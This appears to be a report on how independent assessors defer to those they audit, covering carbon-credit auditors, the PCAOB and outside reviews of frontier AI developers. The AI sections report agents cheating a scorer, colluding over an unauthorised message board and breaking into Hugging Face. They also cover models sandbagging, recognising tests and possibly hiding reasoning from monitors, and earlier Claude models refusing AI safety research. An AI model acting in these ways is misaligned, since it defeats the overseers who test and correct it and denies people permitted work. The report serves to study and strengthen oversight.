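Verra suspended four auditors over 37 rice projects in China that were supposed to reduce methane by changing how farmers irrigated their fields. *Offsetting Accountability* (Ostfeld, 2025), a report for Transparency International U.S., describes how developers divided large operations into dozens of nearly identical projects to stay just below the rules' size limit. Some projects claimed credit for irrigation methods already common in China. In interviews, farmers seemed not to know that the projects existed.

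An auditor that saw only its own projects might have missed the splitting. Verra had all the files and could have found it by comparing them, especially since the same consultancy had written many of them and Verra had approved many on the same day. Learning what the farmers knew required asking them. Verra says its staff review every audit before registering a project. If they reviewed these, they missed the same faults as the auditors.

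Sometimes the audit report itself contained the warning. A 2018 audit of the South Cardamom forest project in Cambodia recorded that activities began in January 2015 but documented no consultation with local communities before August 2017. The project was supposed to obtain their consent before starting. According to Ostfeld, Verra took no corrective action until Human Rights Watch shared its preliminary findings in May 2023.

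The four auditors of the rice projects were the first Verra had suspended. Verra barred them from certifying agriculture and forestry projects. By late 2025 it had taken no public action against the auditors of C-Quest's cookstove projects, and many firms that had verified other flawed projects were still active.

In 2024 Verra introduced a scorecard that rates auditors on consistency, accuracy and adherence to standards. Auditors that score badly must improve or risk suspension. The scorecard's value depends on what Verra compares an auditor's work with. If reviewers mark the report against the rules and the project file, an auditor that copies the developer's baseline into a tidy report could outscore one that builds its own estimate and explains it badly. ICVCM suggests that registries also track large gaps between the credits an auditor approves and those the registry finds eligible.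 This would measure errors more directly, but only those the registry's staff can detect.

### A registry that earns a fee on every credit

Registries have their own conflict of interest. Verra charges a fee for each credit it issues, and these fees brought in $23 million in 2023, nearly 80% of its revenue, according to Ostfeld.

In the earlier forest example, the developer claimed 600,000 credits a year when the correct number was 54,000. At a hypothetical fee of 20 cents per credit, the registry would earn $120,000 a year from the inflated claim and $10,800 from the correct one. Correcting the auditor's mistake would therefore reduce the registry's income from the project by 91%.

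A registry also has reasons to be strict. Its name is on every credit it issues, so a scandal over one project can reduce demand for credits from all its other projects. But registries compete for projects, and developers can choose the rules that suit them. Ostfeld cites a study in which the same forest project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one method as under another. A registry that tightens its rules when its rivals don't may lose projects to them, just as a strict auditor may lose clients.

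Developers and credit buyers also help govern Verra through seats on its board or advisory committees. C-Quest's former chief executive was on the board when Verra approved a cookstove method that his company had played a central role in developing.

### The Integrity Council's recommendations

ICVCM's July 2026 report describes these weaknesses in milder terms and proposes remedies for many of them. The participants included Verra, Gold Standard, several auditing firms and project developers. They didn't all agree with every recommendation, and the council has not committed to adopting them.

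Several recommendations would make it harder for developers to influence auditors. Registries would ban auditors from consulting for clients they audit, including through affiliated companies. They would rotate individual auditors as well as firms, and would stop developers from changing auditors while findings are unresolved. Auditors would have to declare that no part of their fee depends on a favourable opinion, and collect much of the fee before reaching any opinion.

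Early payment would protect the auditor's fee for the current audit but not future contracts, which, according to the economic argument about client payment, create most of the pressure on auditors. The ban on changing auditors would help more, but a developer could still choose a lenient one at the start.

The council recorded direct payment of auditors by registries as an "observation", not a recommendation. Participants thought either arrangement could work with proper safeguards, and warned that changing the payer doesn't remove every threat to impartiality. Like Verra, they opposed fixed fees. These cautions are reasonable, and a registry that earns money on each credit is hardly a neutral payer. But the council would still let developers choose and pay their auditors, although field evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings suggests that this affects the findings.

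Other recommendations apply to the registries that supervise auditors. Their oversight would have to go beyond reading reports to include site visits and checks on "real-world conditions". Registries would also report on auditors' performance, but in a "non-punitive" way, without naming and shaming.

### How the US audit regulator reopens files

The PCAOB, the American regulator of company audits, has more power over auditors than any carbon registry. It selects some of a firm's finished audits, examines parts of them and publishes a report on the firm. The most serious findings concern audits where the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one in which Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a client used to record some of its revenue.

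The inspectors review the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures rather than redoing the audit, and they have no direct access to the company's managers or books. They therefore often can't tell whether the accounts are wrong, and a deficiency in the audit doesn't mean that they are. But inspectors can see whether the auditor gathered evidence, which is what matters for deference.

The table shows the share of the six largest firms' inspected audits that had such a deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

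| Firm or group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms generally did worse than the Big Four. Among firms outside the global networks, the rate in 2024 was 52% at eight firms that the PCAOB inspects every year and 61% at firms it inspects every three years, according to Ohio Society of CPAs (2025). PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) puts the rate for all inspected firms at 39%, down from 46% a year earlier.

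These figures probably overstate how often audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits that they expect to be difficult. Suppose a firm does 200 difficult audits, of which 30% are deficient, and 800 routine ones, of which 5% are deficient. The firm's overall deficiency rate is 10%. If inspectors choose 48 difficult audits and 16 routine ones, they will find deficiencies in about 24% of the audits they inspect.

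Deloitte's results fit this pattern. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 21 of the 138 audits they had chosen for risk, or 15%, and in three of the 45 they had chosen at random or for special topics, or 7%. The numbers are small, and the two rates were the same in 2023. Inspections can also understate deficiencies, because inspectors read only part of each file and may miss faults in the rest.

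### Whether inspections have improved audits

The fall in deficiency rates could mean that inspections work. EY, whose rate dropped from 37% to 5% in two years, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But the rate also depends on how strict the inspectors are. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) points out that earlier trends would have put the Big Four at 14% to 17% in 2025, not 8%. Meanwhile the SEC, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The article says any explanation is speculative, because the PCAOB must keep its dealings with the firms confidential.

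Enforcement also slowed. The PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits in 2025 before its chair left in July and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Enforcement is separate from inspection, so the slowdown doesn't prove that inspectors became more lenient. But nobody publishes a second inspection of the same files, so outsiders can't tell whether a fall in reported deficiencies reflects better audits or weaker inspections.

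Better evidence comes from comparing auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't, because some countries kept its inspectors out, as China did until 2022. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, made this comparison for auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of an inspection makes auditors stricter.

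Improvement in audits may not last. In an international survey of audit regulators, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then rose to 35% in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026).

Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that the PCAOB's current chair plans to spend less effort on individual files and more on firms' quality control systems. A good system can prevent faults in thousands of audits that inspectors will never examine. But focusing on these systems would make inspectors depend more on a firm's description of its own work, as auditors of management systems do in Power's account.

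### Repeat work, published results and lost business

Supervisors can detect deference by reading an assessor's working papers. If the assessor accepted a figure without testing it, the papers should contain no test. A registry that reads only the final report may not notice, because the report can state the same conclusion whether or not the figure was tested. But working papers can also describe a test that nobody carried out, as the pollution reports in Gujarat did.

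Repeating a small share of audits could help deter assessors from signing unsound claims. In the earlier illustration, only a loss above 5 million deterred an auditor with a 2% chance of exposure. Suppose a registry instead repeats 5% of audits at random, and a repeat exposes an unsound claim 80% of the time. Repeats alone then create a 4% chance of exposure, so a loss above 2.5 million is enough to deter the auditor. If each repeat costs as much as the original audit, total audit costs rise by 5%. As with the back-checks in Gujarat, this works only for claims that a second team can measure.

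Publishing each audit firm's results could backfire in carbon markets if developers use them to avoid strict auditors. A registry could prevent this by choosing the auditor for each project and giving more work to auditors whose findings are confirmed when an audit is repeated.

A penalty also has to take business away from the assessor, which is hard when there are few assessors. About ten firms did 99% of recent verifications under the UN scheme, and only 11 of the roughly 80 VVBs in ICVCM's count had approval from five or more programmes. If a firm with half the market stops work, the others have to double their output, compared with an increase of about 11% if it has a tenth. The UN Board faced this problem with DNV and SGS. In 2009 the CDM Accreditation Panel's *Thirty-fourth progress report* included a proposal to protect projects whose validator had been suspended.

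Registries can reduce the disruption by narrowing penalties. Verra's ban on the rice auditors covered only agriculture and forestry. Puro.earth, a registry for carbon removal, can suspend an individual lead auditor and let the rest of the firm keep working. ICVCM also suggests that auditors share the cost of correcting severe over-crediting, but participants warned that liability on a large project could far exceed the fee and drive auditors away.

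The shortage of auditors is a good reason to train more and to phase in penalties, but a weaker reason to keep using an auditor that doesn't test claims. Suspending such an auditor delays honest developers but takes very little checking away from buyers.

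## What outside assessors of AI developers check for themselves

Outside assessors have begun to examine frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almost nobody supervises these assessors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, neither of which existed yet. It found that at the end of 2025 most assessors had the same access to a model as any ordinary user. A few saw confidential material under private contracts. Some of these assessors have published detailed accounts of what they read, what they tested and what they couldn't verify, so readers can see where they relied on the developer's word.

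### What developers claim

| Claim about | Example | What an outsider can do | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | The model can't carry out a long cyberattack alone | Set it tasks and try hard to make it succeed | Abilities that a better method would have brought out |
| Safeguards | Filters block requests for help with weapons | Attack the filters | Attacks that nobody thought of |
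| Behaviour | The model won't sabotage its developer's work | Watch it in staged and real situations | Conduct that differs when nobody is testing |
| Internal practice | The company monitors how its staff use the model | Read records and logs, interview staff | Whatever the company leaves out |

A capability test is conclusive only when the model succeeds. A model that fails to write a working attack program may still be able to write one. The assessor may have given poor instructions or allowed too few attempts, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

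The AI developer Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the model might manage hour-long software tasks reliably in a very expensive set-up, such as one that compared 1,000 attempts and took the consensus. METR didn't consider this a serious danger, partly because of the cost, but it shows how much a model's measured limits depend on the effort put into testing it.

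An assessor that attacks a safeguard, as a penetration tester would, can produce evidence the developer didn't write. Claims about internal practice are much harder to test because the company holds nearly all the evidence. Questioning a model can't reveal whether its developer keeps a more dangerous version for internal use, or whether staff skipped a safety review last month.

### When a model recognises a test

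Claims about a model's behaviour concern what it does in real use, but assessors have to stage most of the situations they want to observe. They might give a model an apparent chance to disable its monitoring software and see whether it does. If the model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, assessors learn little about how it behaves in real use. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to the PIP breast implant factory had the same weakness.

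The formula used earlier for certificates can show how much weaker the evidence from a pass becomes when a model recognises tests. In an invented example, an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims, and uses a test that a safe model passes 99% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. After a pass, the chance of danger falls to about 0.5%. If the dangerous model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, it passes 91% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 5% to 4.6%. An almost perfect record can therefore be nearly worthless as evidence of safety. Running more tests helps only if some of them are realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them.

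Developers can also read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, so a deceptive plan would probably have appeared in its chain of thought. METR accepted most of this argument but doubted that it applied to a model recognising that it is being tested. That may be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down, especially if training has discouraged it from writing suspicious thoughts.

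The same disagreement came up again a few months later over a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it reduced the risk by generating many test scenarios from scratch for each run. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) answered that a model could probably still tell the scenarios were artificial. A new scenario prevents the model from remembering the test but doesn't make the situation realistic.

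METR suggested measuring the problem directly by testing how well a model can tell an evaluation from real use, including after training it to do so. Records of real use would also help because they contain no staged scenarios. But someone has to search them for misconduct, and they can't show how a model would respond to an opportunity it hasn't yet had.

### A scale of reliance on the developer

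Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much an auditor of a frontier developer has to take on trust.

| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor sees and does | What it still assumes | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests one system from outside, in several versions; reads selected documents; interviews key staff | Most company statements are true | Now |
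| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sees some of the system's inner workings, logs and decision records; repeats a sample of the company's tests; interviews staff across departments | The sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving it | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Has full access to all models and training data; follows major decisions as they happen; may examine anything | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
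| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several teams inspect without warning, check hardware for tampering and verify secure logs | Nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for levels 3 and 4 were based on large investments starting soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They acknowledged that assessors at level 1 can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests and glaring gaps in a company's documents, but not whether staff actually do what those documents say. Other fields might not call such work an audit.

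At level 2, an auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use. That would expose careless work and selective reporting. Detecting a determined fraud requires level 3 or 4, where the auditor also accounts for the company's computing power, so a secret training run would leave some of it unexplained.

The scale combines how long the auditor stays, how much of the company it covers, and whether it runs its own tests, though these don't always go together. The description of level 1 includes the auditor's own tests of the model. Yet Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report among the first level 1 audits, even though METR ran no new tests of the model for it. Two level 1 audits could therefore be two steps apart on the four-step scale used earlier for carbon claims.

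The paper also describes level 1 as the peak of current practice. Three of its many authors work at METR, so METR's staff helped write the scale that ranks their own work. They are very unlikely to have favored themselves, since the paper puts their work on the lowest level.

### Reviewing a developer's argument

Anthropic (2025) argued that Opus 4 posed a very low sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on aims its developer never intended would contribute to a later catastrophe. The company asked METR to review its report as a trial of a possible future accountability process. Anthropic's safety policy didn't yet depend on such a report for Opus 4, so METR's verdict would have few consequences for either side.

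METR received the full report, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, along with a critique by an internal Anthropic team and samples of test data. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions its assessment would depend on, including that Anthropic had not trained the model to hide a relevant ability and that the chain of thought METR saw was the model's real output and not a summary.

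Anthropic's most revealing answer concerned pressure on the chain of thought. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question led Anthropic to correct an error that METR couldn't have found alone, because only Anthropic could search the training records. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little evidence to dispute it.

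METR tried to check Anthropic's answers independently by asking to interview employees who hadn't seen them and so couldn't simply repeat them. This is a good method, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account contained no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, though it relied on them in judging what the model could do.

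An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed its report. METR still had objections, for example that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of poisoning a future model's training data, but it agreed that the overall risk was low.

In assessing Opus 4.6, METR also used its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete, and preliminary results from unpublished tests. Partly because of this evidence, it doubted Anthropic's claim that the new model was similar enough to its predecessor for the older model's good behaviour to be strong reassurance. METR marked its view as "uncertain" on Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous aims from the company's assessment.

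METR's other main objection was that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that the model couldn't do dangerous work alone. METR thought the survey could miss an emerging ability. It repeated the objection in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examined part of a separate Anthropic report. METR had earlier found it hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. In the 2026 review, METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

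Anthropic settled some of METR's doubts about Opus 4.6 in private correspondence. METR had worried that the tasks used in training might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic shared the results of an automated scan of those tasks and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, which staff had then checked briefly by hand. METR downgraded the issue from significant to minor. That may well have been right, but readers of the public report can't see the evidence that changed METR's mind.

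Anthropic also told METR about a flaw in one of its own experiments, which measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. The flaw had probably made the model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in the others. Anthropic was candid in disclosing the flaw, and the disclosure shows why METR would have learned more by repeating a few experiments.

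METR agreed that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence.

### Reviewing tests without repeating them

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI asked METR and others to review its method for testing how the model could be misused. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it, so a malicious user could retrain it for harmful purposes. OpenAI did that retraining itself and measured how dangerous the model became in biology and hacking.

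OpenAI said that the retraining needed a lot of resources, and that it preferred outsiders to improve its method rather than repeat similar work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, calls this kind of assessment a "methodology review". The developers' case for it is reasonable, because few outside organisations could match OpenAI's training equipment, and an assessor who retrained the model badly would make it look safer than it is. The review also came early enough to change the final experiments, which an audit of finished work could not do.

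OpenAI accepted recommendations only if they concerned catastrophic risks, improved its tests or its ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days. The first materials it shared came from experiments on another of its models, o4-mini. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's table adds up to eight.

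Some of the recommendations improved the evidence. OpenAI added training data on faulty biology procedures because METR had called a test of such procedures especially important. It was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not beaten the experts. OpenAI also reran its models on a corrected version of the test because the old version had overstated their performance.

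OpenAI was less open about what the scores meant. Under its policy, a model that reaches "High" capability needs stronger safeguards, and METR asked what results would put a model in that category. OpenAI first replied that it considers all the evidence together. It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them or explain how it chose them. METR could help improve the measurement but couldn't tell how close the model had come to "High".

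OpenAI left the conclusion to its own Safety Advisory Group, which judged that the retrained model stayed below the High threshold. METR gave no opinion on whether OpenAI should release the model, and OpenAI hadn't asked for one. A reader who sees METR's name in the model's documentation could easily assume that METR did give one, much as buyers of carbon credits assume that a credit which passed a conformity check represents a real tonne of carbon dioxide.

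An outside assessor could check more without repeating the expensive retraining. If OpenAI had given METR access to the retrained model, METR could have run biology and hacking tests of its own choosing and compared the results with OpenAI's. METR would still have relied on OpenAI to retrain the model competently, but it would have had its own evidence of what the model could do.

### Six days at OpenAI

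In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been running the agents through a hacking test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. It then agreed to an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

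Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by the permitted method, and they looked for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

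Of the assessments described here, this one came closest to the raw evidence. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. It also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But it couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI had also withdrawn the model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR couldn't question it.

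Since OpenAI supplied the data, METR had to find out what might be missing. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted the gaps in its draft findings, and OpenAI invited it back twice and provided almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. A test like this justifies relying on a client's data, although OpenAI also supplied the list of messages.

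METR also corrected mistakes during the extra visits. Until the third visit, it thought that a term in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but the term was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. METR would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the planned two days.

Three people couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. Analysis agents also missed a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR checked what it could by hand but said it had to defer to these agents "to a substantial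 extent" and couldn't rule out deliberate deception.

Most assessors who defer to a client accept the client's evidence. METR obtained the evidence but then depended on its client OpenAI's model to interpret it. A rival company's model might have had different weaknesses, but METR would probably have had to give OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor to use one. METR could at least describe the problem, and it told readers that it was less confident than it would have been about a simpler incident.

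METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover. The investigation left out the similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. These omissions limit what readers can learn about why OpenAI took so long to notice. METR explained in detail what some agents did over several days, but it had no mandate to judge OpenAI's oversight of them.

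### Whether the best work is still at level 1

Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become feasible by mid-2026. The Hugging Face investigation had some features they describe, including access to detailed testing logs and information about an incident. METR's *Featured Research* also lists an exercise from March 2026 in which METR attacked Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. This exercise tested the company's controls, which goes beyond querying its model.

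None of the assessments described here fully meets level 2. The Hugging Face team spent days at the company rather than months, and looked at one incident. It reported interviewing researchers, but level 2 also calls for interviews with security, policy and product staff. The reviews of Anthropic's reports lasted longer but relied mainly on documents and answers from the company. Assessments of developers' overall safety practices still appear to be at level 1 in October 2026, although assessors have gone deeper on particular questions.

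Government testers have had some of the deepest access, sometimes including chains of thought and internal documents. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers have fixed safety problems the two institutes found. The British institute also found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, a problem Anthropic later said it had greatly reduced in Opus 4.6. Such evidence comes from the assessors' own tests rather than the developer's summary, but it mainly concerns models and gives assessors less insight into how the developer makes decisions.

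### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Some AI companies also hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The company decides which of its activities the management system covers. It must then adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. A certification body checks that the company has such a management system and follows it.

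The certificate gives evidence about a company's internal practices that testing a model can't. However, the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, and the auditor doesn't have to find out how dangerous it is. Two companies could hold the same certificate even if one sells a simple customer service program and the other a model that can break into computer networks. The standard's design closely follows ISO 9001, so the doubts raised earlier about auditors who examine procedures instead of results apply here too.

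### Access in place of a fee

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for this work, so the usual argument about client payment doesn't apply to it directly, but companies do give it access and free use of their models. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for the cost of an entire level 1 audit. The credits paid for analysis, not salaries, but the investigation would have been impossible without them.

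An unpaid assessor can still fear losing its client. METR needs developers to invite it back, and they can stop sharing confidential material with it. METR acknowledged that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Few assessors in any field admit this. It isn't clear from the admission how large the effect was, and the experiments on self-serving bias suggest that METR's own staff may not be able to tell.

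Government institutes don't need developers' money either, but in early 2026 developers could still choose whether to take part. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could give it less access to the next model.

Developers also had some control over what METR published. Its agreements with them had different terms:

- Anthropic reviewed the text of the 2025 sabotage review before publication and changed nothing. METR understood that the purpose was to protect confidential information, but it couldn't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.
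- OpenAI had to approve the gpt-oss review. It asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which METR had used to discuss OpenAI's response on the thresholds.
- In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information and limited METR to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR also changed some emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments.

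METR says none of this changed its conclusions. The gpt-oss edit was small, but it removed evidence about the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI hadn't fully adopted. Readers know about the edit only because METR mentioned it in a footnote.

METR has taken some steps to let readers know when something is missing from its reports. At the start of the Hugging Face investigation, it got OpenAI to agree that it could describe the investigation's scope and terms. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text said so. For Opus 4.6, METR judged whether Anthropic's five redactions were justified and accepted them, though it suggested that the company could publish part of one passage. METR (2026) also promised to update its review if later changes to Anthropic's public text materially affected its opinions. Even with these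 measures, readers have to trust METR about what was missing.

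## Rules for outside audit of AI, and the safeguards they contain

METR could publish only what its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic allowed, and both companies could refuse its reviews. Legislators have begun to set such terms. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023, Illinois will require annual audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028, and California passed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. All of these laws let the assessed party choose and pay its auditor.

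### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to screen or rank candidates. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

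The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish one of 0.3 and keep using the software. City rules limit the auditor to certain data, normally records of past applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law doesn't stop anyone from leaving out particular periods, as long as the summary discloses the choice.

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
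|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.13 |
| April to December | 80 of 300 | 75 of 300 | 0.94 |
| Whole year | 120 of 400 | 80 of 400 | 0.67 |

An employer that leaves out the first three months reports 0.94 instead of 0.67, and the auditor's arithmetic is correct either way. The employer may have a good reason for leaving them out, for example that the vendor corrected the software in April, but the auditor can only know by asking what changed and testing the answer. The rules let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor could therefore run its own test applications through the software, while another divides the numbers in the employer's spreadsheet, which is step 2 on the scale used earlier.

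*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, found that auditors often struggled to get even the spreadsheet of data from employers and from the vendors that build the software. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists the reliability of the data among the law's problems. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that has built software to automate these audits, so they have an interest in the market, but they are also well placed to know that a program that computes ratios can't tell which applicants are missing from the file.

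### What employers published and what the city checked

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the legal definition, and outsiders can't see which software it uses. Groves and colleagues report that lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered themselves exempt. An employer with a poor ratio also had a reason to consider itself exempt, so the 18 published reports probably aren't typical.

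The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to enforce the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) says the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department had reviewed bias audits inadequately and handled complaints inconsistently. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

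The gap between 17 and one suggests that the department could have found many of the problems by looking harder. However, these were potential breaches by employers, and they are little evidence of whether the auditors' published ratios were right. After two years of mandatory audits, it was still impossible to tell from the public record whether those ratios were accurate.

### Illinois: auditing a developer against its own promises

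The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. From 2028, each must also hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws on frontier developers, but only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

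The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act that contains these duties, and the main duty is to follow the framework. Since the developer writes the framework, it largely writes the standard for its own audit. Suppose one company promises to run three named tests, with 100 attempts at each, and to add safeguards if the model succeeds more than 20% of the time. Another promises to "consider a range of evidence". An auditor can catch the first company skipping a test, but the second has promised almost nothing it could break. The Act also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague ones.

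One clause in the same section could require more of the auditor. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to assess whether a statement such as "our model can't carry out a cyberattack alone" had a reasonable basis. Confirming that the statement appears in the right document wouldn't be enough. How thoroughly auditors apply this clause may decide whether the Illinois audit involves substantive judgement or only a conformity check.

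The developer must give the auditor all "materials" that are reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. This puts the auditor in a stronger position than METR was in, because the developer can't lawfully withhold a relevant record. But the Act doesn't mention running tests on a model, and it is unclear whether a model counts as material. The developer may also make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect valuable secrets, but they could leave the auditor's working papers too sparse for anyone to check later what it had tested.

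The Illinois General Assembly required auditors to describe their method and the kind of information they reviewed, so a reader could learn whether an auditor read the company's summary of a test or the test logs. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, so the officials who enforce the Act may never see the full report.

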